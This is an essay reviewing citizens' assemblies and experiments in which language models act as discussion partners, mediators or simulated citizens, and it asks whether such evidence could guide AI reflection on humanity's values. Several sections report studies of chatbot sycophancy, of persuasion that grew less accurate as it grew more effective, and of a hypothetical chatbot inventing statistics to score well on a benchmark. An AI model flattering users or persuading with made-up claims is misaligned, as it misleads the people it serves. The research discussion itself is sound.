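Opposition to assisted dying rose in the last months of the French convention, from 19 per cent of members voting against it in late February to 23 per cent in March (Le Quotidien du Médecin). With about 170 people voting, the difference is only about seven votes, and slightly different people may have been present. Still, opposition did not fall, as it probably would have if members had been under strong pressure to conform to the large majority in favour.

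The procedure may have helped. For the early sessions, organizers shuffled members at random into groups of various sizes. Halfway through, members also formed groups with others who shared their opinion. These opinions ranged from only applying the existing law to allowing assisted dying without medical criteria. The groups were enclaves, but they gave opponents time to develop their case together. When the research centre CRÉDOC surveyed members, 32 per cent thought the groups had helped people form or change an opinion, and 27 per cent thought they had limited the confrontation between points of view.

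The opponents' case takes up several pages of the final report. Opponents argued that France should first apply its existing law on palliative care and that vulnerable people might feel they were a burden. They also feared that health workers would leave, that legalization would weaken solidarity, and that any conditions would erode because each would seem unfair to the people it excluded. 92 per cent of members approved the report (CESE), so many of those who rejected its main conclusion must have accepted it as a fair account of the disagreement.

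That account is more informative about values than the vote is. Both sides appealed to fraternity. Supporters thought it was fraternal to help people die at a time they had chosen, with their family around them, while opponents thought that leaving each person to choose their own death was contrary to fraternity. Months of discussion had apparently led the two sides to different views of what a shared value required, more than to different values.

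Even on this moral question, some of the disagreement was about facts. Supporters relied partly on evidence that deep sedation, which French law already allowed for dying patients, can't continue for more than a few days because the drug loses its effect. Opponents relied on a prediction that the conditions would gradually loosen. A member who changed their mind about either claim could have changed sides without changing their values.

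One member, Alexandra, pointed out that many people say they would want to die if Alzheimer's disease stopped them recognizing their children, but nobody can know whether they would still want to when it happened. More information wouldn't solve this problem. A person's considered view in good health may differ from her view once ill, and the members remained divided over how much weight to give instructions written in advance.

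The Irish assembly recorded its minority more briefly. Its ballots counted the "never" votes for every reason, and members could add comments on a form, the Citizens' Assembly's *Member Reflective Exercise* (2017). Laffoy promised that her report would include "dissenting voices" (Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*). Most of the members who had agreed to change the law still disagreed about what it should allow, which the ballots show but the surveys do not. At the end, only five members wanted to keep the constitutional position as it was, but 29 opposed abortion without restriction as to reasons.

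### An assembly with comparison groups

In a smaller Irish experiment, researchers measured opinions at the start. This pilot assembly met in Dublin over a weekend in June 2011 to test whether the format could work in Ireland. A polling company chose its members at random, and seven earlier regional meetings helped set the agenda (We the Citizens (2011)).

Farrell, O'Malley and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, surveyed members before and after the pilot, along with comparison groups, one of which received the same information but did not take part in the discussion. They found that discussion had an effect separate from that of information, which agrees with the tax-sharing result in New Haven. The abortion assembly had no information-only group for comparison. But the pilot lasted only two days and dealt with political and economic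 reform, so it doesn't show whether moral views respond in the same way.

The same team found in *When do deliberative citizens change their opinions?* (Suiter, Farrell and O'Malley, 2016) that opinions shifted more among people who knew less about politics. Farrell and colleagues looked for this pattern in the abortion assembly and did not find it, at least when knowledge was measured by members' own ratings. Members without a degree seemed to change more, but that result disappeared when the researchers also took age and gender into account.

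### Invitations, witnesses and the need to decide

Organizers could partly correct for self-selection by asking about opinions during recruitment. Farrell and colleagues note that a British assembly on Brexit asked people how they had voted in the referendum, and that Britain's climate assembly selected members partly by their attitudes to climate change. Selecting members this way would have given the Irish assembly more opponents of abortion. Those opponents might still not have been typical, since people who accept an invitation may hold their views less strongly than those who refuse, as happened in the Finnish experiment on immigration.

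Organizers can also affect the result, intentionally or not, through their choice of witnesses. In Ireland an expert group, a steering group and the assembly's staff picked the speakers, and Farrell and colleagues did not see how they chose them. The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had abandoned "even the pretence of balance" (Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*). The campaign had just lost the vote and was not a neutral judge, but nobody can say how much the choice of witnesses mattered without a second assembly that heard different ones.

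Both governments also chose the question and the timing. Macron had promised to address the end of life in his second term, and Irish ministers were under pressure to act on abortion. Politicians tend to convene an assembly when a reform already has support, so a series of liberal recommendations could result from the choice of topics as much as from deliberation.

Finally, members who know that a ballot is coming have a reason to make up their minds even if the arguments have left them torn. This might explain why so few of the Irish members were still undecided at the end, but the timing counts against it, because the number of undecided members fell from 25 to 12 during the third weekend alone, more than a month before anyone voted.

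## Experiments with AI as discussion partner or mediator

In most of the studies so far, people changed their minds while deliberating with other people. Researchers have begun to replace people in these discussions with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In some experiments a chatbot takes the place of the other participants, and in others it mediates between participants or simulates all of them. These experiments come closest to directly testing whether reflection with AI leads to the same conclusions as deliberation among people.

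### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked whether talking to a chatbot moves people's views in the same direction as a deliberative poll does. They took 65 policy proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three polls belonged to the America in One Room series, and the fourth was the American part of Meta's poll on generative AI. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each to rate the proposals on one topic, such as tax reform or ranked-choice voting.

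Three quarters of these people, chosen at random, discussed their topic with one of six widely used models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers' only instruction to the models was to keep their names and makers secret. Participants opened with a ready-made message, which they could edit, asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The other quarter, the control group, chatted with a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and afterwards everyone rated the proposals again.

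Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the chats too. The association was statistically significant, though not necessarily strong, for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and Meta's (p = 0.01). In the control group it was not significant for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that the association depended on discussing the topic, not just on using a chatbot or answering twice. But the control group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect there.

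One explanation for the match is that chatbots and briefing booklets draw on the same arguments. A model asked about ranked-choice voting will probably give the standard points for and against it, and so will a booklet that an advisory board has checked. If so, the information people receive may largely determine which way average opinion moves, whoever supplies it.

Hewitt and colleagues take the match as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial. That follows only if the shifts in the polls were improvements, which nobody can observe directly, and most of the overall shift in the 2019 poll had disappeared within ten months. Goyal and colleagues also note that Meta's poll, part of the human benchmark, ran on a platform with automated moderation.

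Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points for Meta's. The equivalent change in the 21 pooled polls was about 2 points, although those participants had days or weeks between surveys to forget their first answers.

The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated GPT-5 less favourably than the others on most questions about the conversation. So how much people like a chatbot is a poor guide to how it affects their views. The similarity is only partly reassuring, because comparing the models with one another won't reveal any slant they all share.

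### Why the parties stayed apart

The polls reduced disagreement, but the chats did not. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points on average. In the chats, it rose by 0.11 for the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 for Meta's. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed in the chats (+0.03).

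The rise in spread calls for some caution because it was significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared ratings before and after the chat, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). The result for the partisan gap is easier to interpret, because the chats did not narrow it as the polls did. This is compatible with the similar shifts in average opinion if both parties moved by about the same amount in the chats, whereas in America in One Room the party that started further away often moved more.

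Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be a reason. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, whereas a stranger from the other party usually doesn't. People may instead have used the chat to work out where they already stood, like the German participants who wrote replies to arguments about letting foreigners vote. In that case, a wider spread would not be a fault.

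*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how sycophantic a chatbot was. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it favoured the person's existing leaning, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised were on the person's side. Yet people with opposite leanings still moved closer together after talking to it. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, 77 per cent of the considerations it raised were on the person's side, and people with opposite leanings no longer moved significantly closer together.

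Sycophancy can therefore cancel the effect of hearing the other side, which supports the suggestion in *DeliberationBench* that it helped keep the parties apart. But an ordinary amount of sycophancy did not stop people from converging in this experiment, so it may not be the whole reason. The two studies also used different tasks and measures of polarization. A stronger test would repeat *DeliberationBench* with some chatbots instructed to press the best arguments against each user's view.

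### Influence without accuracy

A chatbot trained to shift opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls could score well on the benchmark by inventing statistics that push people that way. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to optimize for the benchmark, partly because similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms. They also point out that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did, in which case training it to match the poll would make it worse.

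The danger is realistic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The prompts and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of information, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

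The number of claims seems to matter a great deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI lost its advantage over expert human persuaders when researchers restricted how much it could write. Someone in a ten-minute chat can't check twenty-five factual claims, so they may reasonably be persuaded by the amount of evidence presented and still end up misinformed.

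A lasting change of mind also doesn't show that the reasons for it were good. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. The models in their study were used to persuade, unlike those in *DeliberationBench*, whose effects were smaller. Still, the results show that a person can learn many apparent facts, change her view because of them and keep the new view without getting closer to the view she would hold if she were well informed.

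### A chatbot that asks questions

A chatbot can also ask questions and let users work out the arguments themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasting. Everyone first read a neutral summary of their policy. For the next seven minutes, some people answered a chatbot's questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The 1,173 people who finished then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

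Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher on a standard measure of discussion quality, which covers justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. About 62 per cent of them scored above the median control group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The improvement appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. The researchers used the same language model to question participants and to grade the discussions, which is a weakness, though they checked its grades against a second model and a sample of human judgments.

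Better discussion did not come with more opinion change. From start to finish, people's views moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 after writing alone and 0.79 after the video. But people who had used the chatbot changed more before the discussion and less during it than the control group. This fits Goodin and Niemeyer's idea of "deliberation within", since private thought seems to have produced some of the change that would otherwise have happened in the group.

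In all three conditions, average opinion also moved against facial recognition and work requirements, so there is no sign that this chatbot steered people.

Solitary writing made views slightly more extreme than watching the video did, as Landemore and Mercier's argument about reasoning alone would predict. Li and colleagues report no such effect for the chatbot. During the discussions, the distance between a group's most opposed members fell by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. These differences are suggestive, but Li and colleagues don't report testing whether they could be due to chance.

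### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with AI in deliberation used it as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind that drafts statements for a group to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

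Suppose five people consider whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. The five people see a few winning drafts, rank them themselves, and write criticisms of the top one. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group ranks those. The process takes about fifteen minutes, and the five never talk to one another.

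In one experiment, a participant in each group competed with the machine as mediator and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

Tessler and colleagues also asked people which side of each question they were on before and after. They measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages on the two sides, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides typically moves a five-person group by 40 points, so this is equivalent to one switch in every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39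 per cent.

Reading other people's views was not enough to produce this convergence, since agreement did not change in a comparison condition where participants rated one another's opinions without any group statement. But the AI may not have been essential. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, and they suggest that the cause may be the procedure itself, in which a mediator consults everyone privately and then proposes a statement they can all accept.

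As in a citizens' assembly, the aim is a text the group will endorse, so the convergence may have come from persuasion or from the task. Either could explain why, on two thirds of the questions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did.

### What happened to minorities

When a group began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of cases and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The difference is modest, but careless answering would probably have reduced it, since a majority has more members who can switch sides by mistake. In Sunstein's terms, these groups polarized, whereas groups in deliberative polls moved slightly toward the middle on average.

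The statements treated minorities fairly well. Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into numbers to estimate how far each statement leaned toward either side. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, which was more than their share of the membership, yet opinion still tended to move away from them. Summarising a position generously doesn't necessarily keep it from losing support, and may even make the compromise easier for everyone to accept.

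Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. They had no expert witnesses or briefing materials. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes all 5,734 people in the research as a representative sample, but only these 200 were chosen to be representative.

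| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three. Most of these shifts were progressive, though national pride is not usually a progressive cause. All five were toward agreeing with the statement as worded, so the process may have made people more inclined to agree in general. However, opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant, and views on Brexit did not change.

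Tessler and colleagues checked whether opinion moved more in groups whose machine-written statements leaned toward agreement. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the AI had not caused the shifts. But the check covers only one kind of bias. It probably would not have detected whether the machine consistently left out one side's best argument while keeping its statements between the members' positions.

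### Objections and successors

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organized to produce agreement. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without accepting every view in it. The French convention's report did something similar for opponents of assisted dying. But Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements people would endorse, and people can endorse a statement because it is vague.

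*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them directly. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains, the system picks each of the four statements that people see from sixteen drafts. It therefore rejects 60 of the 64 drafts based on predicted preferences, without anyone voting on them. If the system predicts some people's preferences badly, the statement they would have liked best may never reach them.

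A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that this simulated election contributed more to the high levels of endorsement than any other part of the system. It also accepts that designers must choose how to combine the predicted rankings. Research on an earlier version of the system compared several rules, from one that weighted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Each rule can produce a different statement from the same opinions, and no technical test can settle which rule is fair. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues for rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every group, because a rule that is fair on average can still be unfair in a particular case.

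Other objections concern what people lose when they stop talking to each other. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. Tessler and colleagues agree that their procedure gives people no chance to form such relationships. In America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans warmed to each other after a weekend together, and exchanging private paragraphs seems much less likely to have that effect. AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part, since Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

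*Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A representative would remove that burden, but it would have to change its position when the person would have, and for the same reasons.

### Do simulated citizens change their minds as people do?

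*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared human discussions with simulations of the same people. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person gave a private opinion before and after chatting with the other three members one at a time. The researchers then created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's background, first opinion and reasons.

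The twins agreed with one another too readily. In the main comparison, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among humans and by 0.34 among twins run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. One participant who thought that billionaires' ownership made mainstream news untrustworthy still thought so in the last round, but that participant's twin said it had changed its mind and ended at the opposite end of the scale. After further training on transcripts of real discussions, the standard deviation among twins fell by only 0.06, slightly less than among humans. Training can therefore correct how much the twins converge, although the trained twins still updated their opinions differently from people.

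A harder test is to reproduce a deliberative poll. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. It used 498 simulated citizens, or agents, each given the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents stated a preference, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a separate condition, they went through the same rounds without seeing the other agents' responses. The researchers repeated this with six models.

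| Support for finishing the reactors, among those taking a side | Real participants | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31–49% |
| After the same rounds without seeing other agents | – | 28–49% |

All six models wrongly produced majorities against finishing the reactors. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. A more basic problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the agents' final views were much the same whether or not they could see each other's arguments, so most of the apparent effect of deliberation had another cause.

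Other tests by Jang and colleagues suggest that this cause lies largely in the models. They ran debates on Korean environmental and family policy in groups made up entirely of supporters of one option, entirely of its opponents, or of equal numbers of each. On six of seven questions, the three kinds of group ended with similar positions, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start. The agents' conclusions depended much more on which model produced them than on the agents' starting positions, whereas a human group's conclusion ought to depend at least partly on what its members believe and care about.

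The simulated debates were respectful, the agents answered one another, and most gave reasons for both sides. However, groups in which no agent changed its position scored about as well for quality as groups in which many did, so a high score did not indicate that any agent had reconsidered.

### Conformity, or one mind many times over

Other experiments found that agents respond strongly to one another. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents with different starting views talked for twenty rounds. With some models, their opinions moved almost exactly as they would if each agent kept averaging its own position with the others'. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) found that agents with an assigned opinion kept to their side for twenty rounds if they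 heard from nobody else. When they discussed the issue, agents run on GPT-4.1 stayed in opposing camps, while those run on GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned them.

This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues' finding that agents changed position without hearing from anyone. The instructions may explain the difference. Jang's agents changed far less if a single line reminded them of their starting position, and the agents in the later experiment were explicitly committed to theirs. If so, a researcher can make simulated citizens more or less likely to change position by rewording a prompt, which makes it hard to treat either behaviour as a prediction about people.

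*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used a puzzle with a correct answer, so that agreement could be compared with accuracy. Players must work out which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed the puzzle and created an AI agent for each member, starting from that person's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in complete agreement. Among the agent versions of those groups, 85 per cent did so when run on a DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat mode, and 96 per cent when the same model reasoned at length before answering.

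Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "candle", so that the model couldn't recall the well-known solution. With the model in reasoning mode, 99 per cent of all groups still agreed, but 74 per cent agreed on a wrong answer.

Hiding the agents' messages from one another helps to show whether they agreed because they influenced each other or because they reached the same answer separately. In chat mode, with the original cards, complete agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent of groups, so those agents had mostly been influencing each other. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, because the agents were copies of one model and usually reached the same answer separately. Agreement among five copies of a model is much weaker evidence that a conclusion is right than agreement among five people who reached it independently, because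 a mistake in the model's reasoning will usually appear in all five copies.

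## From citizens' forums to AI-conducted reflection: does the inference hold?

Anyone who wants AI to reflect on humanity's behalf needs some idea of where that reflection would lead. Citizens' forums are an obvious place to look for evidence, but how much we can learn from them depends partly on what the AI would be trying to do.

### What the proposals ask AI to do

In the best-known proposal, Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and then act on the answer. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and a friend who knew where the diamond was would see that. The AI would extend this reasoning to everyone and every subject, predicting what people would wish "if we knew more,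 thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer.

The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Where they diverged, it would leave options open and wait for people to decide. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single moral theory, but the proposal, known as CEV, assumes that people's wishes would overlap enough after reflection for the AI to act on them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, suggests as a minimal example that nearly everyone might still want not to be turned into paperclips.

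In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, describes a system that developers could start building with existing language models. He presents it as a concrete step toward CEV. Developers would collect contested questions that chatbots face, such as what to tell someone who asks about abortion, and pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them with the help of AI assistants. They would record these discussions and use them to train a model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and opinions. When a new question came up, copies of the model, each given a different background, would debate it, and the system would combine their conclusions.

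Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that lets the user object. Pressing it would start a simulated minipublic, and the user could read the whole debate. A real minipublic costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could convene one for each of the millions of value judgments that chatbots make. Leike wants people to keep making the important decisions themselves.

Leike's proposal is meant to represent the values people hold now, so it doesn't depend on where reflection finally leads. It does depend on simulated participants reaching roughly the decisions that real ones would. He notes that more capable simulated participants should make better decisions, but that people's values tend to change as they become more educated and think more critically. Developers would therefore have to make the simulated people smarter without changing what they care about. To keep up with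 moral change, Leike would wait for real people to change their minds and then record new deliberations. He accepts that this would limit moral progress to human speed.

More recent proposals tend to rely less on a final answer. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) keeps CEV's idea of an idealized target but adds a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness. An AI following CEV would deceive people if idealized humanity turned out to approve of some well-meant deception, but this floor would prevent it. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) borrows a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their judgments about cases, their general principles and their background theories until all three support one another. New experience can always lead them to revise the result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative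 artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that it isn't useful to think of alignment as finding a hidden goal that all of humanity shares.

### Does reflection have a single endpoint?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealizing a person leads to one privileged set of values. Suppose a generous woman learns that a certain novel, which contains no false claims or bad logic, turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. Should her idealized reflection include reading it? She now thinks it would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had corrected her values. The location of the diamond settles which choice was mistaken in Fred's case, but if the woman's values are whatever her reflection produces, no comparable fact settles which of her two judgments is mistaken.

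The order in which she reads and experiences things might also matter, even if she eventually gets to all of them. Somebody therefore has to choose a procedure, and that choice involves value judgments. Her present attitudes may not settle it, since she may be torn about how to reflect as well as about what to value. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, and the egoist would approve of the novel. Yudkowsky similarly noticed that different starting definitions of what people "would want" might lead to different stable endpoints, though he thought they might also lead to the same one.

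Carlsmith's doubt is compatible with partial agreement among the possible versions of the woman. Hardly any plausible version would want to spend her life torturing cats, whatever order she read her books in. So reflection may be better at ruling out terrible options than at identifying the best one.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) considers the possibility that some moral judgments are true for everyone. If so, an AI capable of open-minded reflection might reach some of the same judgments as humans. But if they agreed on very little, that wouldn't refute universal moral truth, because either side could be badly mistaken. Agreement would also be hard to interpret, since a model trained on human writing may agree with people because it learned from them.

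Forums provide a little evidence on how much the path of a discussion affects people's conclusions. In the New Haven poll, the order of topics apparently made almost no difference, since groups that discussed tax sharing first moved by 0.31 on the researchers' scale and groups that discussed it second moved by 0.32. But at the AmericaSpeaks town halls, moderates' conclusions depended partly on which table they had been randomly assigned to.

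### From a small dose to a large one

The argument for using forums as a guide goes roughly as follows. A forum makes people's reflection slightly more idealized, because they learn more, think longer and hear other points of view. Forums also move people's views in a known direction. Further idealization would keep moving views in that direction until they settled, so forums indicate where idealized reflection would lead.

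Each part of this argument has problems. A forum contains only some of CEV's ingredients. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says this is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is hatred, which Fred sincerely believes is never a good reason to kill. The AI would predict what Fred would want if he had less hatred, find that he would be horrified by his earlier wish, and disregard it. A briefing booklet only gives people information, like telling Fred which box contains a diamond he wants. The studies of mechanism also found much stronger evidence that forums change beliefs than that they change values. A weekend of discussion may therefore be a reasonable sample of how better information affects people, but it provides little evidence of how becoming better people would affect them.

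Forums also don't move views in a predictable direction. Participants in America in One Room moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and Germans who considered arguments about letting foreign residents vote did not become more supportive of the idea. Findings about how groups behave are more reliable. For example, mixed groups with moderators don't regularly drive their members to extremes. But such findings don't help predict what a group will conclude about a particular issue, such as euthanasia.

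Even if we knew the direction of change, we couldn't tell from one measured shift where views would end up. Suppose average support for a policy starts at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first round of deliberation raises it by 0.09, about the typical net change for a group in the pooled polls. The table shows what would happen under three assumptions about later rounds. The figures are only illustrative.

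| | Each shift is half the last | Every shift is the same | Each shift undoes half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Round 1 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Round 2 | 0.735 | 0.780 | 0.645 |
| Round 3 | 0.758 | 0.870 | 0.668 |
| Round 4 | 0.769 | 0.960 | 0.656 |
| Round 5 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.662 |
| Endpoint | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The columns are identical after the first round but end at mild support, strong support and the very top of the scale. If each shift is r times the one before, with r between −1 and 1, views that start at 0.60 and first shift by 0.09 settle at 0.60 + 0.09/(1 − r). An r of 0.5 gives a final view of 0.78. If r is above about 0.78, the formula gives a number above 1, so views reach the top of the scale. A survey before and after a single event measures only the first shift of 0.09, so it can't be used to estimate r.

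Few studies measured views more than once during the process, and those that did found different patterns. Jang and colleagues report that in the South Korean nuclear poll, support for finishing the reactors rose by about two points after the study materials and then barely moved during the three-day session. At Europolis, support for putting the climate ahead of the economy rose by 0.42 points before the event and by another 0.36 during it. In the French convention, opposition to assisted dying grew slightly in the final months, after members had heard most of the witnesses.

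Such forecasts are also fragile, as the Europolis figures show. If each later shift shrank in the same proportion as the second, support would level off at about 8.8 out of 10. If the second shift had been 0.30 instead of 0.36, a difference that sampling error could easily produce, the same calculation would give 7.3. Extrapolating from both shifts also means treating the two periods as equivalent, although participants spent the first at home and the second in organized discussion.

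### What changes when AI runs the process

Somebody has to choose what to include in a poll's briefing materials, even when an advisory board checks them, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". An AI system would make that choice again in every conversation, and no advisory board could read all of those conversations. A developer's decisions about training could also affect the evidence people see on every subject.

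Some people already reflect on deep questions with AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who ran "logical experiments" on different religions and, after a long exchange with ChatGPT, became largely convinced that Islam was contradictory. According to the study, this kind of reflection feels self-directed and free of social pressure even though the AI constrains and redirects it. If so, people may be less likely to ask what the chatbot left out, because the conclusion feels like their own.

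They would also lose the other people in the room. Yudkowsky warned against predicting what a person would decide "alone in a padded cell", and wanted the AI to model how people would influence one another. But simulated companions can contribute only what the model predicts they would say, whereas participants in Dallas told one another about relatives who had no legal right to be in the country. Simulated companions may also have little influence. When Jang and colleagues gave simulated citizens an argument against their current position, fewer changed sides if it was attributed to another participant than if it had no named source. When the researchers presented it as the simulated citizen's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 per cent changed sides.

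Using the same few models everywhere would make errors harder to average out. Suppose 100 human groups each end up about 0.05 too high or too low on the scale for accidental reasons, such as a forceful speaker. These errors mostly cancel, so the average will typically be off by only about 0.005. If one model guides all 100 groups and pushes each up by 0.05, the average is off by 0.05, and adding more groups doesn't help. Using models from several companies might not help much either, since the six in *DeliberationBench* moved people's views in very similar ways.

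AI could also reflect for far longer than any assembly, which would give small biases time to add up. If a model shifted views by 0.002 in each round, a survey of 500 people would almost certainly miss it, but over 200 rounds these shifts would move an average of 0.60 to the top of the scale. Long reflection is also harder to check. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the news about the diamond immediately, but he might find the conclusion of a thousand years of thought incomprehensible, and then he couldn't tell whether it was an insight or a mistake.

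Finally, forum participants go home and live with their new opinions for a while among their own families and jobs. Much of the policy shift in America in One Room later disappeared, which may or may not have been a loss. Simulated citizens would have no such period at home unless the designers simulated it too. They would avoid one-sided news, but they would also lose the chance for second thoughts, which matters a great deal if the AI acts on their conclusions immediately.

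### What AI could do better

Organizers can return simulated participants to their original state and repeat the deliberation with the arguments in a different order, which they can't do with 500 people after a weekend forum. Leike suggests rerunning each deliberation with a different mix of participants to see how much the result changes. He also suggests trying different ways of combining their conclusions, since an ordinary vote may give too little weight to a minority that cares intensely about the issue. A result that appeared only when economists spoke first, or only under one voting rule, would deserve little trust.

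AI could also represent people who aren't taking part in the deliberation. Leike's example is an Asian transgender man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes the novels of Greg Egan. A random sample of 500 people is unlikely to include him, but a model could try to predict his view. Members of the public could also describe their own backgrounds and see how the system represented them.

How useful this would be depends on how accurately the models represent people. Jang and colleagues compared people of the same sex, age group, education and region on survey questions that asked for a first and second choice. Two matched South Koreans gave the same pair of answers 4 to 8 per cent of the time when they were real people, and 46 to 47 per cent when they were simulated. Simulating more people from a group may therefore add very little of the variety found within it.

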